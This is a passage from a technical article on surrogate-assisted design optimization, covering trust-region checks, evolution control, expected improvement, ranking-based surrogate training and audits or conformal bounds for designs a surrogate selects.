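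Suppose the current wing has 200 counts of drag and the radius is 1. The search finds a wing at the edge of the region with a predicted drag of 190 counts, but the simulation gives 198. The predicted gain is 10 counts and the actual gain is 2, so $r$ is 0.2. The engineer accepts the new wing because it is better, even though four fifths of the predicted gain was surrogate error. The ratio lies between the thresholds and the step length is 1, so the radius stays at 1. The next iteration starts by matching the surrogate to the simulator at the new wing.

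Other results would have led to other decisions. The table assumes that the engineer halves the radius after a poor prediction and doubles it after a good one:

| Predicted gain | Actual gain | Ratio | New wing | Next radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 1.2 | Accept | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 | Accept | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.2 | Accept | 1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | Accept | 0.5 |
| 10 | −3 | −0.3 | Reject | 0.5 |

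In the first row, the surrogate was wrong by 2 counts, but the radius still grows. The rule penalizes only overestimated gains, because the surrogate is used here to find improvements. Alexandrov and colleagues suggest that the ratio could also guide the choice of surrogate. A run of low ratios would be a reason to switch to a more accurate surrogate. A run of high ratios might justify one that needs less computation.

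### Why the value and slope have to match

If the surrogate and the simulator agree in value and slope at $x_k$, only their curvatures can drive them apart. If the curvatures differ by at most $M$, the two can disagree by at most $\tfrac12 M\Delta^2$ within the radius. The predicted gain shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $\Delta$, provided that each search achieves at least some fixed fraction $\beta$ of the gain that a straight-line extrapolation would give. Dividing one by the other gives

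$$|r-1| \;\le\; \frac{M\Delta}{2\beta\,\|\nabla f(x_k)\|}.$$

Suppose the true slope is 20 counts per unit of distance, $\beta = 1/2$ and $M = 40$. At a radius of 1, the ratio can be anywhere between −1 and 3, which includes the 0.2 in the example. At a radius of 0.1, it must be between 0.8 and 1.2. Shrinking the region will therefore eventually produce a real improvement, unless the true slope is already zero.

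From any starting design, the search is guaranteed to reach designs where the slope of the true objective is as close to zero as one likes. This requires the true objective to be smooth and limited in how good it can get, and the surrogate's curvature to stay bounded. Mathematicians call this global convergence because it holds for any starting design, but the search can still end at a local optimum.

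An ordinary neural surrogate doesn't satisfy the matching condition. Training minimizes the average error over many designs, which leaves some error in the value at almost every design, and the loss usually doesn't include slopes. *Shape Derivative-Informed Neural Operators with Application to Risk-Averse Shape Optimization* points out that existing neural surrogates for flow equations typically do not control the error in their derivatives, so their gradients are not guaranteed to be accurate. Training on slopes reduces the mismatch but does not remove it.

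The earlier two-variable example shows what can happen when the engineer skips the matching step. The true objective is $-x^2-y^2$, and the surrogate adds an error of $2y$, which moves its peak from (0, 0) to (0, 1). Suppose the search starts at (1, 0) with a radius of 0.71. The first step leads to (0.5, 0.5), where the true value has improved from −1 to −0.5. From there, every search of the surrogate leads towards (0, 1), and the true value gets worse in that direction however short the step. The engineer therefore rejects every further step, and the radius shrinks towards zero.

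The simulations helped somewhat, since without them the search went on to (0, 1), where the true value is −1. But the regret is still 0.5. Because the error is linear, it disappears if the engineer matches the slope at (0.5, 0.5), and the next step then reaches the true optimum.

Alexandrov and colleagues describe a way to make any cheap model satisfy the condition. Let $c(x)=f(x)/\hat f(x)$ be the factor by which the simulator's result exceeds the prediction. The engineer computes this factor and its slope at the current design, extends it as a straight line, and multiplies:

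$$a_k(x) = \big[c(x_k)+\nabla c(x_k)^{\mathsf T}(x-x_k)\big]\,\hat f(x).$$

For a wing with a simulated drag of 210 counts and a predicted drag of 200, the correction factor is their ratio, 1.05. If the predicted drag falls by 20 counts per unit of one design variable but the simulated drag falls by only 5, the factor must rise by 0.08 per unit to match the simulated slope. After a step of 0.1 in that variable, the corrected prediction is 1.058 × 198, or about 209.5 counts. The corrected surrogate therefore predicts a drag reduction of about half a count, while the raw surrogate predicts 2 counts.

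This correction needs the simulator's slope. Some flow solvers can compute the slopes for all the variables with an adjoint calculation, which takes roughly as much computation as one more simulation. Plaban, Bachman and Renganathan (2025) write in *Derivative-free optimization is competitive for aerodynamic design optimization in moderate dimensions* that adjoint solvers are hard to implement and sensitive to mesh quality. Without an adjoint solver, an engineer with 18 design variables could estimate the slopes by changing each variable in turn, which would take 18 extra simulations per iteration.

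Other methods don't use the slope. *A Rigorous Framework for Optimization of Expensive Functions by Surrogates* (Booker, Dennis and colleagues, 1998) obtains convergence for problems with simple constraints by building a sequence of surrogates as the search proceeds. *A surrogate management framework using rigorous trust-regions steps* (2011) allows any surrogate or rule of thumb to suggest designs inside a trust-region method that needs no derivatives. The underlying method guarantees convergence, so a bad surrogate can waste simulations but can't prevent it.

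### Evolution control

An evolutionary search works with a population of designs, so it has no single current design at which to match the surrogate to the simulator. *A framework for evolutionary optimization with approximate fitness functions* (Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff, 2002) divides the scoring between the simulator and the surrogate, which it calls evolution control. The simulator scores some designs in every generation in the individual-based version, and every design in some generations in the generation-based version.

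Jin and Sendhoff tested the individual-based version on the two 12-variable functions where false optima had misled their searches even after they added 450 random training points. Each generation had 12 designs, and the best three became parents. They varied the number of true evaluations per generation from 1 to 11 and averaged ten runs.

When the designs for true evaluation were chosen at random, the search on the Ackley function converged correctly only with at least nine true evaluations per generation, which saves very little. Choosing the designs with the best predictions worked much better. Five true evaluations were enough to bring the reported best value close to correct, and with more than seven the search came near the optimum. Retraining the network on the new results reduced these numbers to two and about six. On the Rosenbrock function, six true evaluations were enough without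 retraining and five with it.

It makes sense to check the designs with the best predicted scores. If the engineer simulates a random half of the population, a badly overestimated design has an even chance of going unchecked and becoming a parent. Simulating the half with the best predictions would always catch it. Checking only the top three would not be enough, because once simulation lowers their scores, unchecked designs with slightly lower predictions can take their places.

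The two thresholds on the Ackley function correspond to overestimation and regret. With retraining and two true evaluations per generation, the reported value of the best design was accurate, but the search had not yet found a near-optimal design. Finding one took about three times as many true evaluations per generation.

In the generation-based version, the share of true evaluations depends on how well the surrogate has been doing lately. At the end of each cycle of generations, the program measures the surrogate's error $E$ on the newly simulated designs and sets the number of simulated generations in the next cycle:

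$$m_{\text{next}} = m_{\min} + \left\lfloor \frac{E}{E_{\max}}\,(m_{\max}-m_{\min}) \right\rfloor.$$

The brackets mean rounding down. With a minimum of one generation, a maximum of five and an error half the largest tolerable one, the simulator scores three generations in the next cycle. Jin and Sendhoff measure the error only where the population currently is, since an evolutionary search mostly takes small steps. They also weight the new training data by the distribution from which the optimizer draws its next candidates, so that the network fits best where those candidates are likely to fall.

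They used this version to design the cross-section of a turbine blade, with one network predicting pressure loss and another the angle of the outgoing air. Over 185 generations, the search ran the flow solver 874 times. An evolutionary search without surrogates made the same number of runs in about 73 generations. The pressure loss was 0.110 with the surrogates and 0.113 without them, and the angles were almost identical. Since the search with surrogates had settled by about generation 120, Jin and Sendhoff estimated that it saved over 30% of the computing time.

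That saving is modest and comes from one comparison. The solver scored around 40% of all designs, whereas the WingBench searches had 32 CFD evaluations for up to 4,096 predictions. Jin and Rasheed (2005), in *Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*, repeat the rule that about half of each generation needs a true evaluation. They also describe testing whether the surrogate selects the same parents as the simulator would, which is more useful than measuring its numerical error.

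### Seeking uncertainty instead of avoiding it

Jin and Rasheed list several other ways to decide which designs to simulate, including choosing those with the most uncertain predictions. This would be a very poor rule for choosing a design in offline optimization, but it can be a good one during a search with true evaluations, because a poor result wastes only one simulation and the designer doesn't have to build the design.

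Expected improvement makes this precise. It is the average amount by which a design would beat the best simulated value so far, $b$, counting any worse result as zero. If the prediction has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ and the uncertainty is normal, then

$$\mathrm{EI} = (m-b)\,\Phi(z) + s\,\varphi(z), \qquad z=\frac{m-b}{s},$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are again the standard normal probability and density. Jones, Schonlau and Welch made this quantity the basis of a search method for expensive simulations in 1998.

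Suppose the best simulated wing saves 12 counts of drag, and two untried wings both have a predicted saving of 10 counts:

| Uncertainty of the prediction | Prediction minus uncertainty | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 count | 9 | 0.008 |
| 10 counts | 0 | 3.1 |

An offline designer who subtracts the uncertainty prefers the first wing by a wide margin. But a designer who can run a simulation should run it on the second wing, because the first has almost no chance of beating 12 counts.

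The three wings from the discussion of penalties show how such a search proceeds. Wing C had a predicted saving of 22 counts with an uncertainty of 15. It has the highest expected improvement, so the designer simulates it first; an unrestricted offline search would also have chosen C. The simulation gives its true saving, 8 counts. Wing B now has the highest expected improvement, and its simulation gives 12 counts. The expected improvement of wing A is then under 0.01 counts, so the designer stops and keeps B, the best of the three, after using one simulation on the overestimated C.

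A trust-region check mainly catches overestimates of a design's performance. Sampling where the surrogate is uncertain also helps find designs whose performance it underestimates. In Forrester and Keane's example, the search evaluated only the predicted minimum each time and never found the deeper valley. A search by expected improvement may sample that valley if the surrogate's uncertainty is large between the known points. If the surrogate is overconfident there, this search can miss the valley too.

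Plaban and colleagues tested this kind of search on airfoils and a wing. Their surrogate was a Gaussian process, a statistical interpolator that gives an uncertainty with every prediction. They minimized the drag of a symmetric airfoil near the speed of sound with 4, 8 and 16 design variables, running one simulation per step. The search did about as well as optimizers that used gradients from an adjoint solver, as measured by the total number of simulations and gradient calculations. This measure counts the two equally, although a gradient calculation often took much longer than a simulation in their solver.

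### Retraining a neural surrogate on optimized cars

Fan, Bin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator*, retrain a large neural surrogate for car drag whenever its predictions seem unreliable. The surrogate is a mixture of experts, a network with several sub-networks and a gate that sets the weight of each one's prediction. They trained it on simulations of variants of a people carrier, an SUV and a sedan. Each car had 150 variants, made by reshaping a few regions such as the edge of the bonnet and the rear spoiler. On held-out variants, the predicted drag coefficient was off by 1.16% on average.

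Two checks decide when to run more simulations. Before the search, the program compares the new car with the training cars in the network's internal representation. If the car is too far from all of them, engineers simulate variants of it and fine-tune the network, adding another expert to it. After the search, the program measures how unusual the selected design is. A typical design passes, but an unusual one is run through the flow solver, and the engineer accepts it only if the prediction was within 2.5% of the simulated result and the drag fell. Otherwise, the engineer simulates more designs around it, fine-tunes the network and restarts the search over the full design space.

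The first check flagged a second sedan, which differed from the original in its proportions and details. Fan and colleagues simulated 150 variants of it, used 120 for fine-tuning and tested the network on 15 others:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ | −18.42 | 0.9525 |
| Average error | 14.88% | 1.84% |
| Pairs of cars ranked correctly | 60% | 92% |

An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and predicting the average drag for every car gives an $R^2$ of 0. At −18.42, the squared error is more than 19 times as large as it would be using that average. But the $R^2$ values are hard to reconcile with the absolute errors reported beside them. Together, they imply that the original network was off by more than 0.3 on at least one test car, while the sedan's drag coefficient was only 0.2745. The average error and the rankings are safer to rely on.

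The original network ranked only 60% of pairs correctly, when guessing would give 50%, so it was a poor guide to which changes would help. A uniform overprediction of 15% would not have affected a search, because it would have left the ranking intact.

With the fine-tuned network, the search found a sedan with a predicted drag coefficient of 0.2599. The flow solver gave 0.2541, lower than the prediction and 7.43% below the starting car's. This confirms the final design but doesn't show how much the fine-tuning contributed, because Fan and colleagues did not run the search with the original network. They also do not report the drag of the best of the 150 simulated variants, which an engineer could have picked without a surrogate.

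The SUV provides a direct comparison, because they checked its optimized shape before and after retraining near the optimum. The savings are in counts, relative to a starting drag coefficient of 0.3645:

| | Predicted saving | Simulated saving | Simulated reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original surrogate | 256 | 159 | 4.36% |
| After retraining near the optimum | 248 | 290 | 7.96% |

The two designs had almost the same predicted savings, but the first fell 97 counts short of its prediction, while the second exceeded its prediction by 42 counts. The second design was 131 counts better than the first, so the first design's regret was at least that large. This is a single case, and restarting a randomized search may account for some of the improvement.

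The people carrier and the original sedan passed without retraining, and CFD confirmed drag reductions of 10.52% and 4.17%. But the 2.5% tolerance is loose because it applies to the car's total drag. For the original sedan, it amounts to about 74 drag counts, while the predicted saving was 130, so a design that delivered less than half of its predicted saving could have passed. The trust-region ratio would be a stricter test because it compares the actual saving with the predicted one.

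### Costs and remaining errors

Adapting the surrogate to one new sedan took 150 simulations. A ShapeBench car simulation needs 90 core-hours, so at that rate the adaptation would take 13,500 core-hours. That much computing makes sense if the engineers will optimize many versions of the car, but much less sense for a single search.

Noise in the simulator is most harmful late in the search. As a trust region shrinks, the predicted gains shrink too, but the noise stays the same size. Suppose a new wing is truly better by half a drag count and each simulated drag has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 count. The new wing will then look worse 36% of the time, and the engineer will reject a good step and shrink the region unnecessarily. The optimizer's curse also returns on a smaller scale, because the wing that looks best among 32 equally good ones would appear about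 2 counts better than it is. Rerunning the solver usually doesn't help, because errors caused by the mesh or by incomplete convergence tend to repeat.

A failed simulation produces no drag value for training the surrogate. Jin and Sendhoff leave such results out when they estimate the surrogate's error. If retraining also leaves them out, the surrogate still predicts a high score for the failed design, and the search may keep returning to it. Failures are frequent enough for this to matter. In WingBench, most requests for a CFD score produced none. One solution is to train a classifier on the failures, as Sharpe and Hansman did for NeuralFoil. Plaban and colleagues cite earlier work that did the same for conceptual aircraft designs.

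The convergence guarantee promises only a local optimum, and in practice an optimizer may not reach even that. When Plaban and colleagues tested optimizers on the symmetric airfoil, none brought the slope of the drag fully to zero. They suspect that the measured slopes were erratic because the adjoint solver had not fully converged. Restarting from other designs can find a better optimum, but each restart requires its own simulations.

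True evaluations only bring the surrogate closer to the simulator, which has errors of its own. Duruisseaux, Kossaifi and Anandkumar (2025), in *Fourier Neural Operators Explained*, note that a learned surrogate inherits the assumptions and numerical errors of the solver that produced its data. Retraining on optimized designs makes the surrogate reproduce those errors more closely in the region being searched. Fan and colleagues measured one such error by repeating a sedan simulation on a mesh with over three times as many points, which changed the drag coefficient by 0.29%, or 8 counts. That is small compared with the 204 counts saved on the second sedan, but it would be large compared with a predicted gain of 10 counts. A finer mesh can't reveal errors in the turbulence model or the assumed flow conditions.

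## Predicting whether a surrogate's chosen design will hold up

A high-fidelity check shows whether one selected design is as good as predicted. Engineers often want to know sooner, for example when choosing among several surrogates or when using one to select many designs that nobody will simulate. They could judge a surrogate by its average accuracy, how well it ranks designs, its slopes, or tests on a sample of the designs selected with it.

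### Average accuracy

In Ma and Zhao's example with 10,000 candidates, a surrogate explained 99.95% of the variance and still selected a worthless design. The same construction works for any even number of candidates $N$. If the surrogate predicts $1+\beta$ for one worthless candidate and is exact on all the others, then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{4(1+\beta)^2}{N}.$$

Adding enough candidates brings $R^2$, the share of variance explained, arbitrarily close to 1, but the regret still equals the full range of the objective.

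Two surrogates can have the same mean squared error even though one selects the best design and the other selects a poor one. Suppose one wing among 10,000 saves 10 counts of drag and the others save nothing. Surrogate A is off by 0.2 counts on every wing, so it still ranks the best wing first. Surrogate B is exact except on one of the wings that save nothing, for which it predicts a saving of 20 counts, so it selects that wing. Both surrogates have a mean squared error of 0.04.

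For errors that average zero, they bound the optimizer's curse from both sides. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected overestimation of the selected design is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(N+1)},$$

even if the errors are correlated. If the candidates are equally good and the errors are independent and normal, it is at least

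$$\left(1-\tfrac1e\right)\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac1N\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With errors of 2 counts, the bounds are 2.9 and 6.1 counts for 100 candidates, and 4.7 and 8.6 for 10,000. The exact values calculated earlier, 5.0 and 7.7, lie between them. Both bounds grow like $\sqrt{\ln N}$, so the overestimation has no upper limit.

These constructions show what can go wrong, but not how often. In *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, Tan, Xue and colleagues (2025) examined this on five Design-Bench tasks. They trained surrogates with five methods, including plain regression and COMs, using eight random seeds for each. They measured each surrogate's squared error on good designs that the benchmark withholds from training, and compared it with the true score of the best design that gradient ascent found.

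They also tried a measure of ordering. For every $k$, it takes the share of the surrogate's top $k$ designs that belong to the true top $k$, and then averages over all $k$. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with the final score, where 1 means that the surrogates that did better on the measure always found better designs:

| Task | Squared error | Ordering measure |
|---|---|---|
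| Ant | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| D'Kitty | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Superconductor | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| TF Bind 8 | −0.24 | 0.52 |
| TF Bind 10 | −0.57 | −0.09 |

Squared error predicted design quality poorly on every task, and on TF Bind 10 the surrogates with lower error tended to find worse designs. The ordering measure did better on every task, but with 40 surrogates per task, chance can easily produce correlations of up to about 0.3. Only the results for D'Kitty and TF Bind 8 are clearly above that. An offline designer couldn't compute either measure, because both require the true values of the withheld designs.

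### Correct ordering

Ma and Zhao's exact condition for safe selection, introduced earlier, is that the surrogate correctly orders every pair of designs whose true values differ by more than the tolerance $\varepsilon$. In their proof, if the surrogate gets such a pair wrong, a search over just those two designs can return the worse one. If it gets every such pair right, the selected design can't be more than $\varepsilon$ below the best, because the best design would then have had a higher prediction and been selected instead.

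The condition applies to every pair, and 10,000 wings form almost 50 million pairs. In practice, researchers measure the share of pairs in the wrong order, which has the same weakness as average accuracy. In the 10,000-candidate example, the surrogate ranks one worthless design above the 5,000 good ones. It therefore misorders a randomly chosen pair of one good and one worthless design only once in 5,000 cases, yet the search selects the misranked one.

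Tan and colleagues train surrogates on order directly. Their best version uses a loss called ListNet, which compares a list of true scores $y_j$ with the predictions for the same designs:

$$-\sum_j p_j \ln \hat p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{y_j}}{\sum_i e^{y_i}}, \qquad \hat p_j = \frac{e^{\hat f(x_j)}}{\sum_i e^{\hat f(x_i)}}.$$

Adding a constant to every prediction leaves this loss unchanged, so the network doesn't have to learn the overall level of the scores. The exponentials also give good designs more weight. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, a design two standard deviations above the average has about seven times the weight of an average one. The loss is lowest when the predicted differences between designs equal the true ones, so it depends on more than the order of the designs.

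The network was trained on 10,000 random lists of 1,000 designs each, and its predictions were then rescaled to suit the usual step sizes. Among 22 methods on the five tasks, the ListNet version had an average rank of 2.2, a version with another ranking loss had 2.7, and the best method without a ranking loss had 5.9.

To isolate the effect of the loss, Tan and colleagues replaced squared error with ListNet in nine existing methods. The score rose in 37 of 45 cases, stayed the same in six and fell in two, though most of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs. On Ant, plain gradient ascent improved only from 0.273 to 0.280, while their full method scored 0.949. Most of the full method's advantage must come from its other parts, such as the way it builds training lists or its search settings.

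*On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for ranking. It defines the ranking error as the probability that the surrogate fails to rank a random near-optimal design above a random worse one. For a surrogate trained on pairs of designs, the paper bounds this error by the ranking error on the training pairs, plus terms for the model's flexibility, the limited data, and the mismatch between the training designs and the near-optimal ones.

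For a surrogate trained on squared error, they start from a simple observation. If a near-optimal design is truly better than a worse one by at least $\gamma$, the surrogate can misorder them only if it is off by at least $\gamma/2$ on one of the two. The probability of an error that large is at most $4/\gamma^2$ times the mean squared error, so

$$\text{ranking error} \le \frac{4}{\gamma^2}\left(\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{near-optimal}} + \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{worse}}\right).$$

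If both mean squared errors are 1, a gap of 20 counts limits the ranking error to 2%, but a gap of 2 counts gives a limit of 200%, which doesn't constrain the error. When performance varies continuously with shape, some designs fall just inside the near-optimal group and others just outside it, so the gap $\gamma$ is practically zero.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that ranking provably beats regression when the gap is small and the ranking surrogate fits its training pairs well. But they compare two upper bounds, and the real errors may be far below either. The regression bound also omits the mismatch with near-optimal designs, although that mismatch affects regression too.

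The mismatch term suggests training mostly on pairs that contain one design from the best 20% of the data and one from the rest, as their method does. They tested it on the Branin function, a two-variable test problem with three equally high peaks, using only the worst 60% of the designs as training data. A surrogate trained on squared error missed one of the peaks, while theirs recovered all three. On Design-Bench, their method had the best average rank of seven methods, but its scores differed from those of Tan and colleagues' method by less than the variation between runs.

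On the Branin test function, every surrogate's ranking error grew as the comparison included designs farther from the training data. The upper bound on the error also grows with distance, and Lyu and colleagues regard this as an intrinsic limit of offline optimization. An upper bound doesn't show that the error must be large, but other theoretical work has found problems where every offline method fails.

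### Correct slopes

Even a surrogate that satisfies the ordering condition can mislead a gradient-based optimizer. In the earlier ripple example, the surrogate's error never exceeds 0.01, so it correctly orders every pair of designs whose true values differ by more than 0.02. Gradient ascent still stopped at a design with a regret of 0.198. The ordering condition protects a search that finds the design with the highest prediction, but gradient ascent can get stuck before reaching it. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover this kind of failure.

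A limit on the error's slope gives a different guarantee. Suppose the slope of the surrogate's error is never steeper than $\zeta$. Between two designs, the error can then change by at most $\zeta$ times the distance. If the search finds a design whose prediction is at least as high as that of the true optimum, regret is at most the difference between the two errors, and therefore

$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \;\le\; e(\hat x) - e(x^*) \;\le\; \zeta\,\|\hat x - x^*\|.$$

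If the surrogate's slopes are off by at most 1 count per unit and the designs are 3 units apart, the regret is at most 3 counts, even if the surrogate overestimates every wing's drag by 50 counts.

Hoang and colleagues' gradient matching is meant to keep these slope errors small by training a surrogate on the differences between pairs of known designs. When data are scarce, *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* proposes training the surrogate first on synthetic functions, so that it learns slopes many of them share, and then on the few real designs. With either method, a small training loss does not guarantee small slope errors at the designs an optimizer will visit.

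*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (September 2026) examines where a surrogate has to be accurate. It starts from results by Balkanski and Singer, who constructed a family of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. An algorithm can easily minimize these functions if it can evaluate them, and it can learn them accurately on average from a moderate number of samples. But no algorithm that has only such samples can guarantee a value much closer than 0.5 to the minimum. The minimum depends on a hidden grouping of the variables, and the samples reveal most of that grouping but not the part needed to find the minimum.

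The paper then proves that accuracy along the optimizer's own path is enough in three settings. One of them is gradient descent on a convex function, where the search returns the average of the designs it visits. If the surrogate's slopes are off by at most $\zeta$ at those designs, then

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{(G+\zeta)D}{\sqrt T} + \zeta D,$$

where $G$ is the steepest true slope, $D$ is the largest distance between two permitted designs and $T$ is the number of steps. With $G=20$, $\zeta=1$, $D=1$ and 400 steps, the regret is at most 2.05 counts. More steps shrink the first term towards zero, but the 1 count from the slope error remains.

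This is a weaker requirement than accuracy everywhere, but an offline designer can't check it because the path depends on the surrogate and nobody knows the true slopes along it. Many design problems are also not convex. The paper's method links known designs into paths of improving scores and trains a diffusion model on them. The paper calls the connection between this method and its theorems "motivational rather than a formal implication". On five Design-Bench tasks, the method had the best average rank among 25 methods, at 3.1, and a ranking method came second at 4.8.

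The paper therefore disputes that average accuracy is sufficient, but it lists ranking losses among the ways to align a surrogate with the search. Its agreement with the two ranking papers is not independent confirmation, because Rong-Xi Tan, Ke Xue and Chao Qian coauthored all three.

### Auditing the designs a surrogate selects

An engineer can also test selection directly. The obvious test is to simulate some random designs and count how many the surrogate overestimates by more than a tolerance. If that share is $p$ and the search picks the best prediction from $N$ random candidates, the probability that it picks an overestimated design is at most

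$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

For $p=1\%$ and $N=100$, the search has at most a 63% probability of picking an overestimated design. The probability reaches this limit when the overestimated designs have the highest predictions, because the search then picks one whenever the pool contains one. It can be close to zero if the surrogate overestimates only poor designs whose predictions are still too low to be picked. The random sample gives the same 1% in both cases.

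Ma and Zhao recommend testing the selected designs instead:

1. Draw a pool of candidates, with the same size and from the same source as in the real search.
2. Let the surrogate select one.
3. Run the true evaluation on that design only, and record whether the surrogate overestimated it by more than the tolerance.
4. Repeat with new pools.

About 300 rounds without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of selections fail. With random designs and pools of 100, the engineer would have to show that $p$ is at most about one in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 evaluations.

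This audit detects overestimation but not regret. To detect regret, the engineer draws one extra random design in each round, evaluates it along with the selected one, and records the fraction $q$ of rounds in which the extra design is better by more than $\varepsilon$. An unselected candidate is statistically like an extra draw, so if the audit's pools contain $N-1$ designs, the probability that regret exceeds $\varepsilon$ is at most $Nq$.

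Because of the factor $N$, this guarantee requires many evaluations. Limiting the probability to 10% for pools of 100 takes at least 5,990, and Ma and Zhao prove that no other kind of audit can do fundamentally better in the worst case. The test can also reject a perfect surrogate, because the extra design is sometimes better than everything in the pool.

A much smaller audit can set a floor on the true value of most later selections. The engineer evaluates 120 selected designs and uses the 12th-lowest true value as the floor. With 95% confidence, later selections will fall below it at most 20% of the time. If the surrogate is weak, the floor will be low, so the engineer can see the problem, and the guarantee still holds.

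### How well the audits predicted regret

Ma and Zhao tested these ideas on three problems where they knew the true value of every candidate. The candidates were 1,152 settings of a gradient-boosting model, 576 settings of a support-vector classifier, and the 15,625 small image-recognition networks of a benchmark called NAS-Bench-201. They trained 432 surrogates of six types. Half learned from random candidates and half from the worse half of the candidates, as in offline optimization. The table shows how strongly each diagnostic's ranking of the surrogates correlated with their regret when they selected from pools of 100:

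| Problem | Training data | Audit statistic $q$ | Share of misordered pairs | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | Random | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Gradient boosting | Worse half | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Support-vector classifier | Random | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Support-vector classifier | Worse half | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | Random | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | Worse half | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

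$R^2$ predicted regret fairly well on the gradient-boosting problem but poorly on NAS-Bench-201. The audit statistic was the best predictor in all six conditions. Ma and Zhao acknowledge that this is partly by design, because the audit simulates the selection whose regret it predicts. They also estimated $q$ from far more rounds than an engineer could practically run. With 120 rounds, the audit statistic's correlations fell to between 0.80 and 0.94, which was still higher than those for $R^2$ in every condition.

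Even 120 rounds take 240 evaluations, whereas the surrogates for the two smaller problems were trained on only 40 to 160. For the support-vector classifier, 240 evaluations would cover more than a third of the 576 settings.

Two surrogates for that classifier are the clearest example of what a random sample can miss. Both were ridge regressions, a kind of linear model, built the same way. In a random audit, they overestimated 24.7% and 25.2% of the candidates by more than the tolerance. When they were used to select from pools of 1,000, one never picked a candidate it overestimated by that much, and the other always did. A pool of 1,000 random draws from 576 settings contains any given setting 82% of the time, so the selected setting is nearly always one of the surrogate's few top-ranked settings. The failure rate therefore depends on whether the surrogate overestimates those few.

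Ma and Zhao looked for warning signs that an engineer can check without further evaluations. On the gradient-boosting problem, ridge regression surrogates that failed usually made a top prediction far above any value in their training data, or gave their highest predictions to settings far from that data. For surrogates that were themselves gradient-boosting models, neither sign helped identify failures, although only seven of those 60 surrogates failed. The absence of both signs doesn't show that a surrogate is safe.

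The way training designs are chosen also affects whether a surrogate passes the regret audit. On a synthetic problem with eight variables, a surrogate trained on random designs needed 600 of them to pass. One that kept adding the designs it predicted to be best needed 1,800, because its data left false peaks elsewhere uncorrected. Once a surrogate has failed, however, correcting its highest predictions first works better than correcting random ones. In another synthetic test, starting with the highest predictions repaired failing surrogates after 50 to 530 true evaluations, while 6,400 random corrections repaired none.

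### When an audit is worth its evaluations

On NAS-Bench-201, the best-predicted of 100 random networks was in the true top 1% about a quarter of the time. Screening therefore takes about 4 evaluations to find a top-1% network, compared with about 100 when networks are evaluated at random. But it first requires 200 evaluations for training and 120 for the audit, so it saves evaluations overall only if the engineer wants about four or more good designs. For a single wing, it is better to skip the audit and simulate the selected wing.

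An audit applies to one trained surrogate, one true objective and one source of candidates, so the engineer has to repeat it when any of them changes. Ma and Zhao switched the objective on NAS-Bench-201 to accuracy on two other image datasets, and a new audit of 120 evaluations gave a valid floor in all 24 cases.

An optimization program should never count the surrogate's predictions as evaluations. Suppose two designs have true values of 0 and 1, but the surrogate predicts 1 and 0. If the program repeatedly records these predictions as measurements, its confidence intervals shrink around the wrong values, and it certifies the worse design without having truly evaluated either one.

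All three problems are searches over finite lists of model settings or network architectures, and the pools are random draws from those lists. Ma and Zhao did not test continuous shape design, so the correlations may not hold there. A continuous optimizer reaches shapes that no random pool would contain. To audit it, an engineer would have to repeat the whole optimization from new starting points and simulate each result. A CFD evaluation takes 30 core-hours in WingBench, so 300 rounds would need 9,000 core-hours. If the runs all converged to one shape, as runs did for the ShapeBench car, they would amount to a single test.

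### Conformal certificates for individual candidates

Conformal prediction uses a surrogate's errors on known designs to put a lower bound on the value of a new one. The engineer sets aside some known designs and computes a scaled overestimate for each:

$$s_i = \frac{\hat f(x_i) - y_i}{u(x_i)},$$

where $y_i$ is the true value and $u$ is the surrogate's estimated uncertainty. Suppose 90% of these scores are below $Q$. A new design from the same source will then have a true value above $\hat f(x) - Q\,u(x)$ about 90% of the time. The surrogate doesn't have to be accurate for this to hold, because a bad surrogate simply gets a larger $Q$.

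An optimizer's candidates come from a different source, since it seeks out high predictions. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization*, models this shift by assuming that the optimizer proposes designs with probability

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\hat f(x)/T},$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the known designs and a lower $T$ means a more aggressive search. The method then gives each known design's score a weight of $e^{\hat f(x_i)/T}$ when it computes $Q$. With $T=2$ counts, a wing with a predicted saving 6 counts larger than another's gets about 20 times the weight. $Q$ therefore depends mainly on errors at designs like the ones the optimizer proposes.

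The candidate also gets a weight, and because its true error is unknown, the method treats that error as infinite. If the candidate's weight is more than 10% of the total, no finite 90% bound exists and the method cannot certify the design. Suppose there are 100 known wings with identical predictions, and $T$ is again 2 counts. A candidate with a predicted saving 5 counts larger already has 11% of the total weight, so it cannot be certified. To certify a candidate 20 counts ahead, the engineer would need about 200,000 such wings.

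Choi tested the method on a one-variable problem in which all candidates lay outside the range of the training data. One part of that region was truly good, and in another the surrogate badly overestimated poor designs. The method had to certify candidates that would reach a target value. The results are averages over 40 repetitions with 300 candidates each:

| Rule for accepting a candidate | Accepted | Accepted candidates that met the target | Lower bounds that held |
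|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction reaches the target | 100% | 41% | n/a |
| Unweighted 90% bound reaches the target | 50% | 77% | 42% |
| Weighted 90% bound reaches the target | 17% | 99.6% | 99% |
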